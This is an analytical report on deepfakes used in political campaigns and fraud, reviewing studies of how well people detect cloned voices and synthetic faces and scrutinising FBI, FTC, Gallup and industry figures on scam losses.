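Check Point claims more broadly that misinformation campaigns and phishing both use look-alike domains, cloned pages and forged sender addresses. Its example is Doppelganger, a Russian-linked operation that copied the websites of Reuters, *The Washington Post* and Fox News. The same method can be used to publish a false story about a candidate on a copied news site or to create a copied donation page. This overlap between election threats and fraud doesn't depend on deepfakes.

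Researchers had noticed before the 2026 campaign that AI was being misused for both financial gain and election interference. Recorded Future's *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) covered 82 deepfakes of public figures from the year to July 2024 and listed financial gain and election manipulation among their aims. Stockwell (2025), in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, included both financial scams and attempts to reduce turnout among the misuses of AI in the 2025 elections.

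The 2024 call in Biden's voice came closest to being both election interference and fraud. According to Dale, the consultant behind it was working for Dean Phillips's Democratic presidential campaign and hired someone to clone the voice. Like a scam call, it carried no label and urged people to act against their own interests.

### How the two uses differ

Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, faced both fraud and a political deepfake in 2026. Somebody set up a fake shop for his re-election campaign using an address in Iceland that many dubious websites share, and nobody knows who received the money. The campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican who wanted to run against him, released a deepfake in which Ossoff appears to say he has only seen a farm on Instagram. Collins' spokesperson told Reuters that the campaign would be "at the forefront" of such tactics. The campaign defended its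 deepfake to reporters, while the shop's operators stayed hidden and, as far as Eppley's account goes, used no deepfake.

A campaign video is also recorded in advance for a large audience, whereas a fraudster who calls one employee may have to hold a conversation. However, the criminals in the Arup case also played recordings.

The biggest difference is that a deepfake can help a political campaign even if it fools nobody, while a thief gets nothing from an employee who recognises the fake and hangs up. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that people may keep their negative feelings about a politician even when they know that an advert is synthetic. Nate Persily of Stanford thinks the main harm is that dishonest people will dismiss genuine footage as fake, which also doesn't require a deepfake to fool anyone. But a thief needs to deceive only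 one person with access to money, whereas a campaign has to sway many voters to change a result.

### Remedies that help against only one threat

Labels are the main legal response to political deepfakes. Reuters reports that no federal rule restricts AI in political messaging, and that most of the 28 states with laws on it require disclosure rather than ban the material. Daniel Schiff, who studies deepfakes at Purdue University, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers don't stop false adverts from persuading voters. Labelling rules do even less against fraud, since a criminal will not label a fake call. Meta already required advertisers to disclose altered footage of real people, but the Tech Transparency Project found no such disclosure on the Trump and Musk adverts it examined.

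Texas has a stricter law, under which publishing a deceptive deepfake to influence an election is a crime punishable by up to a year in jail, but only within 30 days of the vote. The NRSC's March video fell outside that period. Fraudsters work all year, and federal law already prohibits impersonating a candidate to solicit contributions. They are hard to find because people who register domains supply their own details, which nobody can verify.

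A callback check, which means contacting the person on a number already known to be theirs, could reveal that someone is impersonating a finance chief before the company pays. It doesn't help a voter watching the Talarico video, because the video contains no request that the voter could confirm. Luís Costa, Surfshark's head of research, advises people who see a surprising video of a candidate to check whether an established news outlet is reporting on it. That advice is sensible for a public clip, but it doesn't help an accounts department that receives a private call, because no news outlet will have reported on the call.

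The FBI gives separate advice on election crimes and fraud. In another alert on October 15, the FBI (2026) listed lying about the time, place or manner of voting to keep people from voting as a federal election crime. It told voters to find their polling place through official websites and to report false information. In the fraud alert, it instead told people to research sellers and never to treat a donation as an investment. In both alerts, it recommended looking up political committees with the Federal Election Commission.

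Platforms could act against both threats if they knew who was behind an account. In October X suspended more than 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iranian, Russian and Chinese influence operations, Markovic reported, although suspending accounts would not stop scammers who use the phone. Meta checks the identity and mailing address of anyone who wants to run political adverts in the US. It adopted this check after Russia used its adverts to interfere in the 2016 election. The check should also deter scammers, but Meta approved all 63 of the scam advertisers that the Tech Transparency Project identified. Thirty of them were still advertising at the end of September 2025, after Meta had removed some of their adverts for breaking its rules.

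## Can people tell a deepfake from the real thing?

In recent tests, most people did somewhat better than guessing at recognising cloned voices, and no better than guessing with AI-generated photographs of faces. CBS News, citing Doppel, reported that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake. That sounds much worse, but it could be consistent with the test results, depending on what Doppel counted as recognising a deepfake.

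### Where the 10% figure comes from

The figure has no traceable published source, so it is unclear who took the test, how many recordings they heard or what counted as success. It may come from Doppel's *Phish or Fact*, an online quiz in which players hear five recordings of the company's leaders and decide whether each is genuine or a voice clone. *Deepfake Defense* (Townsend, 2025), which announced the quiz's launch in October 2025, includes no scores, and the link between the quiz and the figure is only a guess.

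If "recognising" meant a perfect score on a quiz like this, a figure under 10% would be unsurprising. A player who guesses has a 3% chance of getting all five right (0.5 to the power 5), and one who is right 63% of the time has a 10% chance. With eight recordings, someone who is right 70% of the time has only about a 6% chance of a perfect score. Perfect scores will be a little more common than this if some people are better at the task than others.

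The news site DIGIT reported a test in which Americans tried to tell five celebrities' real voices from AI copies. Only 2% got all five right, but 42.7% picked out the real Oprah Winfrey and 28.5% the real Prince Harry, so the success rate depends heavily on how the test is scored. DIGIT also wrote that 35.5% got at least one right, which can't be correct if 42.7% were right about Winfrey.

CaraComp's *Deepfake Scams Hit 1 in 15 Australians* (2026), published ten days after the CBS article, gives a much more optimistic figure. It reports that about one in four people cannot spot a deepfake, which implies that three in four can. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, took the figure from an article in The Conversation about a review of 19 studies. Both numbers divide people into those who can spot deepfakes and those who can't, but the same listener may recognize one cloned voice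 and miss the next.

### Hits, false alarms and guessing

Researchers usually give people a mixture of genuine and fake recordings and ask them to label each one. The hit rate is the share of fakes that people correctly call fake. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine recordings that they wrongly call fake. Someone who calls everything fake has a hit rate of 100%, but their false alarm rate is also 100%, so they haven't told anything apart. Psychologists therefore combine the two rates in a measure called sensitivity, or *d′*:

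*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A sensitivity of 0 means people are guessing. A listener who catches 84% of fakes and wrongly suspects 16% of genuine recordings has a sensitivity of about 2.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy only when a test has two possible answers, so scores from tests with more answers can't be compared directly with those from two-answer tests. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 earlier papers on voices. Five reported accuracy between 60% and 80%, and six reported lower figures. The lowest score was 16%, for recordings that mixed genuine and fake speech, but those listeners had three answers to choose from. In another test, people recognised a clone of a familiar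 professor's voice only 37% of the time, but they had five possible answers, including "no idea".

The other recordings in a test also affect the result. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played the same 40 genuine voices to two groups. One group heard them mixed with generic AI voices, which imitate nobody in particular, and called 81% of the genuine voices human. The other group heard them mixed with clones and called only 62% of them human. The clones were better fakes, and they seem to have made people doubt the genuine voices.

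### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the commercial service used to make the fake Biden call. They asked 300 listeners to judge whether recordings, which lasted about five seconds on average, were real or cloned. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the genuine voices. They did clearly better than guessing overall, but about a fifth of the listeners scored 50% or less on the clones. Listeners were more accurate on longer recordings.

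A separate group of 304 listeners heard recordings in pairs and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were synthetic. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener confused two similar-sounding people only 11% of the time, so they weren't just answering "same" to everything. This result matters more for fraud than the first one, because an employee who answers the phone is likely to wonder whether the caller is the boss, not whether the voice is synthetic.

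Listeners did worse in a study by Lavan and colleagues. Fifty people heard 40 genuine voices and 40 clones, each speaking one sentence, and called 58% of the clones and 62% of the genuine voices human. Their average sensitivity to the difference was 0.10, which was not significantly different from guessing. When the researchers repeated the test with another 50 people and added generic AI voices, listeners called 70% of the clones and 72% of the genuine voices human.

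The two teams used the same cloning service, so their results probably differ partly because they prepared the recordings differently. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the genuine and the fake voices, and those sounds might have helped listeners tell them apart. The claim that nobody can hear the difference is roughly right for a single clean sentence but too strong for less polished recordings.

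*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments and heard fakes from 138 systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes and recognized 64.1% of the genuine recordings as real. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect. Players caught 61.3% of these, compared with about three-quarters of the fakes from some older kinds of system. The game played difficult fakes more often than easy ones, which lowers the average detection rate. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and has an interest in the finding that commercial voices are realistic.

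In a similar game in 2021, players caught 72.9% of fakes and accepted 72.7% of genuine recordings. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech, not worse at hearing the flaws in fakes, but judging by their numbers, both seem to have happened. If players had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes, about 80% by the formula above. Instead, the hit rate fell slightly while false alarms rose, and sensitivity dropped from about 1.2 to 0.9. Newer fakes are probably harder to detect, and the extra suspicion offset most of the resulting drop in the hit rate. The comparison is not exact, because the genuine recordings also came from different collections.

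Smaller studies have reported worse results. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 openings of scam calls about bank fraud, tax, lotteries and prizes. AI voices read half and people read the other half, from the same scripts. Listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, and they were often fairly confident when they were wrong. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into every script.

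An accuracy of 37.5% means that listeners were wrong more often than right. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' other finding, that sensitivity was close to zero. The test used only two AI voices and two human readers, so one wooden reader could have changed the result considerably. The AI voices were also generic, so the test doesn't measure whether people can recognise a clone of someone they know.

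In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording they thought were synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance when the whole recording was synthetic, but they rated qualities such as expressiveness and clarity differently for genuine and synthetic speech. They seem to have heard a difference without recognising it as a sign that the speech was synthetic.

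### Faces and video

The largest recent test of faces is *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Florida. The researchers showed 2,203 students 200 faces each, half photographs and half AI-generated, and asked them to rate each face from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Overall accuracy was 49%. Students recognised 67% of the real faces but only 31% of the fakes, so they judged about two-thirds of each kind to be real. From the full range of ratings, the researchers calculated that a student shown one real face and one fake would rate the real one higher about 53% of the time.

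None of the traits the researchers measured, such as analytical thinking and internet skills, predicted who would do better. The fakes came from StyleGAN2, an older Nvidia image generator, and the researchers had removed images with visible flaws. Because the faces belonged to strangers or to no real person, the result applies better to a fake dating profile or job applicant than to a fake finance chief whose face the employee knows.

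People tend to overestimate their ability to spot AI-generated faces, according to Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026). The researchers tested 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching real faces. PsyPost described the super-recognisers' advantage over the other 89 as subtle.

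Videos are easier to judge than still pictures. In the second part of the Florida study, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos of people talking about everyday subjects, and accuracy rose to 63%. They recognised 75% of the genuine videos but only half of the fakes. Students who scored well on a test of analytical thinking did slightly better, but everything the researchers measured explained only about 10% of the differences in accuracy between students. The fakes came from an older collection, and some current ones are probably harder to recognise.

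People may also be good at spotting deepfakes in poor-quality footage. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 deepfake detectors. The people did better, most clearly on videos recorded with mobile phones.

The rates below come from the main tests. The sensitivities are rough, because they use each group's average rates instead of each person's answers.

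| Test | People | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice clones, Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.7 |
| Voice clones, first test by Lavan and colleagues | 50 | 42% | 38% | 0.1 |
| Many kinds of synthetic voice, Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.9 |
| Faces, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 2,203 | 31% | 33% | about 0 |
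| Videos, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | 1,901 | 50% | 25% | 0.7 |

Earlier research had similar findings. *As good as chance*, by Diel and colleagues, combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Müller and Choong cite the participants' accuracy as 55.5% overall and 62% for audio, the highest of any medium. Diel and colleagues last searched for papers in October 2024, and Somoray, Miller and Holmes searched only up to December 2023 for *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, so neither review covers the fakes of the past two years.

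### How a real call differs from a test

In a 2023 test by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, listeners caught 73% of fake voices, but they knew that some of the voices were fake. The researchers acknowledged that this made the task easier, The Decoder reported. A fraud victim has no such warning and will probably do worse.

Fakes are also much rarer in real life than in tests. If one call in 1,000 used a voice clone, someone as suspicious as the listeners in the first test by Barrington and colleagues would doubt about 326 of the 999 genuine callers and still have a 39% chance of missing the clone. An accounts department could not operate with that many false alarms. Most people therefore give callers the benefit of the doubt, which reduces false alarms but causes them to miss more fakes.

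A poor phone line probably helps the criminal too. In the papers that Gohsen and colleagues compared, people said they had listened for background noise, echo and poor recording quality. A genuine call may have all of these on a bad line, and a victim can easily blame the line for anything odd about a clone. The larger voice tests used recordings played through a computer or phone, not live calls.

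Mild distraction may do little to make people worse at telling real voices from cloned ones. Gohsen and colleagues cloned the voices of four well-known newsreaders and tested 30 people, who did a simple memory task while they listened. The task did not generally make them less accurate, and they became more accurate when they watched related news footage instead. But the group was small, and a memory task is much less upsetting than a call from a child who seems to be in trouble, when hurry and fear presumably make people less careful.

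Having money at stake could make people better or worse at spotting a deepfake. An employee who is about to send $2 million has much more reason to concentrate than a volunteer who receives $5 whether their answers are right or wrong. But the employee may also be afraid of annoying the boss.

Knowing the voice should help a victim detect a clone, although the evidence is limited. The test with the professor's voice suggests that familiarity does not guarantee detection. However, Barrington and colleagues cite a study in which people judged political speeches, many by familiar speakers, with at least 80% accuracy when they had both sound and video. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), people in that research found synthetic voices harder to recognise as fake than a voice actor's imitations. A clone may therefore fool people who would have detected a human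 impressionist.

The victim's biggest advantage is that they can ask questions, which none of these tests allowed because participants were judging recordings. A conversation gives the victim more of the voice to listen to, and the caller may not know what a real relative or colleague would know. This helps only if the victim gets a chance to speak, which the employee at Arup apparently did not.

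People may pay even when they suspect a scam. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often went along with scam calls after saying they were suspicious. The voice may also matter less than what the caller says. SecureLogix, a phone-security company, drew that conclusion from a study of 4,100 US adults by researchers at Harvard Kennedy School, Meta and elsewhere, who compared six commercial voice systems with human callers.

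### Does training help?

The evidence is more encouraging for faces than for voices. Researchers have trained people to spot AI-generated faces, according to Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026). But training on photographs doesn't help people detect a fake voice on a phone call.

Mai and colleagues found that playing people examples of fake speech beforehand improved their accuracy only slightly. In Müller and Choong's game, where players learned the right answer after every recording, accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. The gain may be partly due to weaker players quitting sooner, since players could stop whenever they liked.

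In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested training more directly. Thirty Mandarin speakers judged 297 sentences, listened to about 12 minutes of stories labelled "human" or "AI", then judged 297 new sentences. Their sensitivity to the best clones did not improve significantly (0.27 before training, 0.34 after). Recordings of their brain activity showed different responses to human and AI speech after the training, but not before. Longer training might teach people to use that difference, but this has not yet been shown.

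The training also made the listeners much more likely to answer "AI", even for genuine voices. They may have noticed that two-thirds of the labelled stories were synthetic and adjusted their guesses. Training staff with a series of fake calls could have the same effect, and a company might conclude that the training had worked because employees reported more of the fakes. It should therefore include some genuine calls and count how many of those employees reject.

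## How much do consumers lose to deepfake scams?

Nobody has a reliable figure for what consumers lose to deepfakes. The closest official US figure is $893 million for 2025, the total loss in complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI in any way. It includes scams that used a chatbot but no deepfake, and it leaves out victims who never complained or never suspected AI. The larger sums in the headlines, from $68 billion to nearly $200 billion, are estimates for all scams.

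### What the scams look like

In a family emergency scam, a caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. In February 2020, a lawyer in Pennsylvania took a call from what sounded like his son, asking for $9,000 in bail. He nearly wired the money to someone who claimed to be the son's lawyer, and stopped only because his real son phoned him. In *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Ferraro (2026) called this the earliest such case he knew of. The father believed software had cloned his son's voice, though Ferraro cites no forensic evidence. In a better-known case from 2023, a mother heard what sounded like her teenage daughter saying she had been kidnapped, and the caller demanded $50,000. The mother called her husband and learned that their daughter was safe at home, according to Farid (2025), in *This Month in Generative AI*.

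These calls account for little of the reported losses, though they are the usual example of voice cloning. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses to such "distress" scams at a little over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total. Either most families reach their relative before they pay, or few of those who pay report it to the FBI.

Celebrity investment adverts cost victims far more. Heidi Swan, a 62-year-old healthcare worker, saw deepfake videos of Elon Musk offering an investment, first on Facebook and then on TikTok. She saw the offer so often that she decided it had to be true and opened an account for more than $10,000, according to CBS News' *Deepfakes of Elon Musk are contributing to billions of dollars in fraud*. Swan told the network's Texas reporters that the videos still looked and sounded like Musk to her, even though she now knew they were fake.

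In the cryptocurrency schemes that the FBI describes, once an advert has drawn the victim in, criminals move the conversation to a messaging app, show the victim false profits on a fake trading platform and encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, they demand taxes and fees as well. A scam that can run for months takes more money than a single panicked phone call. Reported losses from investment scams involving AI came to $632 million, or 71% of the AI-related total, across 4,356 complaints, an average of about $145,000 each.

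Criminals also pose as officials and doctors. For *United States of Scams*, a report published in June 2026, the polling company Gallup interviewed a woman in her 40s who had posted that two of her cats were missing. A caller claiming to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed emergency vet, who told her that surgery on one of the cats would cost about $780. She was still waiting for news when her husband called the real police, who told him it was a scam. Nothing in her account points to AI, and the criminals didn't need it because she was expecting a stranger's voice. This is consistent with the FBI's figures for 2025, when people reported losing $798 million to government impersonators but only $7.1 million of that was in complaints that mentioned AI.

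Fake doctors appear more often in adverts. *The New York Times* reported in July 2026 on hundreds of AI-generated "doctors, healers and wellness influencers" who promote supplements, many apparently to older women, according to Ferraro. Buyers who receive useless pills may never think of the purchase as fraud, so complaint figures probably miss most of these sales.

### What the FBI's AI figure includes

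The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them (2.2%) "AI related", and these accounted for 4.3% of the losses. The label means the information in the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence".

That definition is much broader than deepfakes. It would even cover a fake trading scheme that only claims to use AI. In *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) describes this sales pitch as usual in this kind of fraud. The complaints also include 763 about harassment or stalking, which are not scams. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, so the crimes behind the remaining 8,868 complaints are unclear.

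The definition is also too narrow, because it counts only losses where the victim noticed the AI. The FBI points out that losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, against $632 million for those with a reported link to AI, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't show it, because the gap would be the same if the other scams had used no AI.

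The figure also cannot show whether AI-related losses are rising, because the FBI did not record the label in 2023 or 2024. Winters points instead to total losses, which he says "absolutely exploded" once generative AI became commercially available, which he dates to the end of 2023. His own numbers support this only weakly. Reported losses rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $6.9 billion in 2021, $12.5 billion in 2023 and $20.9 billion in 2025. They grew 67% in the last two years, compared with 81% in the two years before. The latest rise is the largest in dollars, but fraud was growing at least as fast in percentage terms before criminals had these tools.

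The same FBI series casts doubt on the "billions" in the headline about Musk. CBS News took that figure from a forecast by the consulting firm Deloitte. Doppel uses the same forecast, which starts from $12.3 billion of AI-enabled fraud in 2023. That is almost exactly what people reported to the FBI as losses from all internet crime that year. In 2025, the losses reported in complaints mentioning AI were less than a tenth of that amount. Deloitte's starting figure could be right only if it includes a great deal of fraud that nobody reported, or that nobody connected with AI.

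### The Federal Trade Commission's figures

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, collects reports from the public and nearly 180 other sources. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) lists 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion. About half of the money was lost to investment scams. Impostor scams were the most common complaint, with over a million reports and more than $3.5 billion in losses. The impostor figures include scams with and without AI, and Ferraro notes that the FTC does not count investment scams that use deepfakes separately.

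One of the FTC's sources is the FBI's complaint centre. Adding the two agencies' totals together would therefore count some losses twice.

Most victims don't report to either agency. The FTC cites 2021 research which found that only 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. Gallup found more recently that victims reported 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, while 55% of victims told their bank. Among those who told nobody, 75% thought reporting would not get their money back and 58% did not know where to report.

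Victims who complain also tend to have lost more. In Gallup's survey, the share of scams that victims reported to federal authorities was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. This partly explains why the average complaint to the FBI involves a loss of $20,699, while half of the victims in Gallup's survey lost $500 or less.

### Gallup's $68 billion

Surveys can count victims who never reported a scam, because they question a random sample of people. Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults in January and February 2026 with the Stop Scams Alliance. The alliance's funders include JPMorganChase, Meta and Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. Gallup defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, which leaves out most identity theft and card fraud. Six percent said this had happened to them personally in 2025, or about 15 million people if the sample is representative.

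To estimate the total loss, Gallup multiplied the unrounded share of victims by the adult population and by the average loss:

0.058 × 267,241,508 × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

Dividing $68 billion by 15 million gives much the same average, about $4,500 each. The median loss across the scams in the survey was much lower, at $500. If all 15 million people had lost that amount, the total would be $7.5 billion. Most of the $68 billion therefore comes from a minority of people with large losses.

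The sample included only about 300 such people (6% of 5,173 respondents), and each respondent represents roughly 52,000 American adults. One more respondent who had lost $100,000 would have raised the national estimate by about $5 billion. Gallup accounts for this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion, which news reports of the $68 billion figure could usefully have included. The estimate could also be low because Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household.

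Survey estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Gallup found that 24% of adults had lost money to a scam at some point in adulthood. In the same month, AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) reported that 17% had been "scammed into giving away money". People may disagree about whether a purchase that never arrived, such as a pair of earrings, counts as a scam.

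Other estimates multiply the losses in complaints to account for victims who didn't report. The Consumer Federation of America puts the cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the losses reported to the FBI. Winters gives a range of seven to 25 times reported losses. The FTC has estimated that fraud cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. This method assumes unreported losses resemble reported ones, but Gallup's survey suggests they are smaller. For scams of $2,000 or more, which account for most of the money lost, a reporting rate of 20% implies a multiplier of about five.

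The federation also estimated losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by seven, so it has all the faults of the FBI's label and depends on the further assumption that people report AI scams at the same rate as other crimes.

| Estimate | Amount | What it measures |
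|---|---|---|
| FBI, all complaints, 2025 | $20.9 billion | Reported losses to internet crime, including companies' losses |
| FBI, AI-related complaints, 2025 | $893 million | The part of that total in which the complaint mentions AI |
| FTC, all fraud, 2025 | $15.9 billion | Losses reported by consumers, including some also in the FBI's total |
| FTC, impostor scams, 2025 | $3.5 billion | The part of the FTC's total lost to impersonators, with or without AI |
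| Gallup, 2025 | $68 billion ($33 billion to $114 billion) | Survey estimate of adults' losses to all scams, reported or not |
| Consumer Federation of America, 2025 | $148.2 billion | The FBI's total multiplied by about seven |

### How much of the money involved AI?

Gallup asked victims whether the scam had included "AI or a deepfake", and 12% said yes. That figure is a share of scams, not of dollars lost. Taking 12% of the $68 billion total to estimate that AI scams cost Americans $8 billion would be valid only if scams with AI cost the same on average as scams without it.

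The total lost to deepfake scams could vary widely with the average loss per victim. Twelve percent of 15 million scam victims is 1.8 million people. If each lost $500, the total would be $900 million. If each lost $40,000, about the average for an AI-related complaint to the FBI, the total would be $72 billion, more than Gallup's estimate for all scams in the country. Gallup could narrow this range by publishing the losses of the deepfake victims in its survey. But only about 57 of the survey's 472 scams involved deepfakes, so two or three large losses would largely determine the average. The 12% figure also has a margin of error of three or four percentage points.

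The 12% includes scams against other members of respondents' households, but Gallup based the $68 billion only on respondents who were victims themselves.

Surveys and complaint forms cannot establish that a criminal used AI. A victim of a good voice clone may think the caller was a skilled mimic, or may not have thought about it. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect, which suggests that 12% is too low. But victims may also blame AI when the scammer used an ordinary stolen photograph, especially after a year of news about deepfakes. A phone call usually leaves no recording for an expert to examine.

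### Do 77% of targets lose money?

A frequently repeated statistic suggests that scams using cloned voices usually succeed. On October 19, 2026, CaraComp's *Deepfake voice scam news today* (2026) reported in its headline that 77% lost money to voice scams. The article was about an INTERPOL awareness campaign, but CaraComp credited the number to a compilation of deepfake statistics by a company called Bright Defense, not to INTERPOL.

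The statistic probably comes from a survey of about 7,000 adults in seven countries, published in spring 2023 by McAfee, a security software company that sells protection against such scams. If so, it was more than three years old when CaraComp presented it as "news today".

The percentage also applies only to the roughly one in ten people who said they had received a cloned voice message, 77% of whom said they had lost money. In a survey of 7,000, that group would be about 700 people. It includes only people who believed the voice was a clone. Someone who sends money to a false grandson usually finds out what happened, but someone who hangs up on an odd call may never learn that the voice was fake. A survey like this will therefore count most of the successful scams but miss many of the failed ones.

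The number is hard to believe in any case. It implies that nearly 8% of all adults (77% of one in ten) had lost money to a cloned voice by early 2023. Gallup found that 24% of Americans have at some point lost money to a scam of any kind. Voice cloning would have to account for about a third of all scam victims, at a time when the technology had only just become widely available.

A later survey produced a much lower rate. Ferraro reported that Hiya, which sells protection against unwanted calls, estimated in late 2024 that 26% of UK residents had received a voice-clone call in the past year and that 35% of those had lost money. This still implies that 9% of the population lost money to cloned voices that year, which is more than the 6% in Gallup's American survey who lost money to scams of every kind.

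About four in five people who reported an impostor scam to the FTC in 2025 had lost nothing, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026). Most of those scams probably didn't involve a cloned voice, and people who report scams aren't typical of people who get scam calls. To measure how often calls with cloned voices succeed, researchers would also need to count the failed calls, and only the criminals have a record of those.

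### Do older people lose more?

Older people do not seem to fall for scams more often than younger adults, but they lose more money when they do. Ferraro told the Senate committee that older adults are five times more likely to lose money in a scam, citing the founder of a charity that teaches them to use technology, but the surveys don't support that. *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* (Ash, 2026), a summary of the Gallup results, reports no difference in victimisation by age, and Pew Research Center's *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (2025) found that online scams and attacks were common across age groups. In its reports for 2023, the FTC found that people aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money.

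Yet AP-NORC found that adults aged 60 or older were more likely than younger ones to encounter scams daily. Older people may be warier, as Gallup also found that 80% of them call scams a major threat, compared with 51% of adults under 40.

The evidence on the size of losses is much stronger. In the FTC's 2023 data, the median loss was $804 for people in their seventies and $1,450 for those aged 80 and over. The average loss per complaint to the FBI in 2025 rose steadily with age, from about $5,000 for people in their twenties to $38,500 for those aged 60 and over. That oldest group reported losing $7.7 billion in all, 59% more than the year before.

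A likely reason is that older people have more money to take. Many have retirement savings that they can move in a few transfers, and a criminal running an investment scam has reason to keep going until the account is empty. A few very large losses again make up most of the total. Older Americans reported about $2.4 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2024, and victims who had lost more than $100,000 accounted for roughly 68% of it, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. Allowing for unreported fraud, the FTC estimates that older Americans lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion.

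The pattern is stronger in complaints that mention AI. People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these complaints in 2025, or 14%, but accounted for $352 million of the losses, or 39%. They lost an average of about $112,000 each, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else, including people who did not give their age. The FBI does not say how much of the older victims' AI-related losses came from investment scams. If the share is similar to that for all ages, they lost far more to schemes like the one that caught Swan than to callers imitating a grandchild.

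## How much do businesses lose to deepfake fraud?

No source gives a reliable total for what businesses lose to deepfakes. The closest official US figure is $30 million for 2025, from complaints of business email compromise that mentioned AI. Business email compromise is fraud in which a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier to get a company to send money. Victims reported losing $3.05 billion to all business email compromise that year, with or without AI. Surveys suggest much larger losses from deepfakes. In a September 2026 survey, a quarter of the large companies that had encountered or suspected a deepfake attack put the cost of a single incident at $1 million or more.

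The FBI counts money that victims say they lost, while the surveys also count suspicions, failed attempts and the time staff spend cleaning up after fraud.

### Business email compromise

The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise in 2025, with an average loss of about $123,000. Only investment fraud ranked higher on IC3's list of the costliest crimes.

About 0.5% of the complaints, 135 in all, mentioned AI. They accounted for about 1% of the losses, with an average loss of about $224,000. That is nearly twice the average for the whole category, but a few large losses could explain the difference. The AI label also covers more than deepfakes. The FBI's account of how criminals use AI in these frauds begins with chatbots that write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name.

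The FBI's $30 million figure for 2025 is almost certainly too low. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* points out that the FBI's AI label misses victims who didn't mention AI. The group charged in New York allegedly took about $129 million from companies in under two years, more than four times the FBI's figure. Some of those companies were outside the United States and had little reason to complain to IC3. Others may have gone straight to an FBI field office. The FBI warns that its ransomware totals leave out reports made to field offices, and its payment fraud totals probably do too.

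The $3.05 billion is more useful as an upper limit. If an employee wires money to someone posing as the finance chief, the loss belongs in this category whether or not anybody notices the voice was fake. The losses that US victims report from deepfakes of executives and suppliers therefore can't be much higher than $3.05 billion a year. They are probably far lower, because criminals can run the same fraud with an ordinary email or a false invoice. The limit doesn't cover losses that companies never reported.

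The category doesn't match corporate losses exactly. People aged 60 and over reported $568 million of the total. Some of them were presumably reporting on behalf of a business, but others may have lost their own money. The category also leaves out fake job applicants, whom the FBI counts under employment fraud, where victims reported almost $13 million in AI-related losses. The FBI says that applicants who fake their voices in online interviews generally seem to want access to a company's network, so the later damage may be much greater than the reported loss.

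### How many companies have encountered a deepfake?

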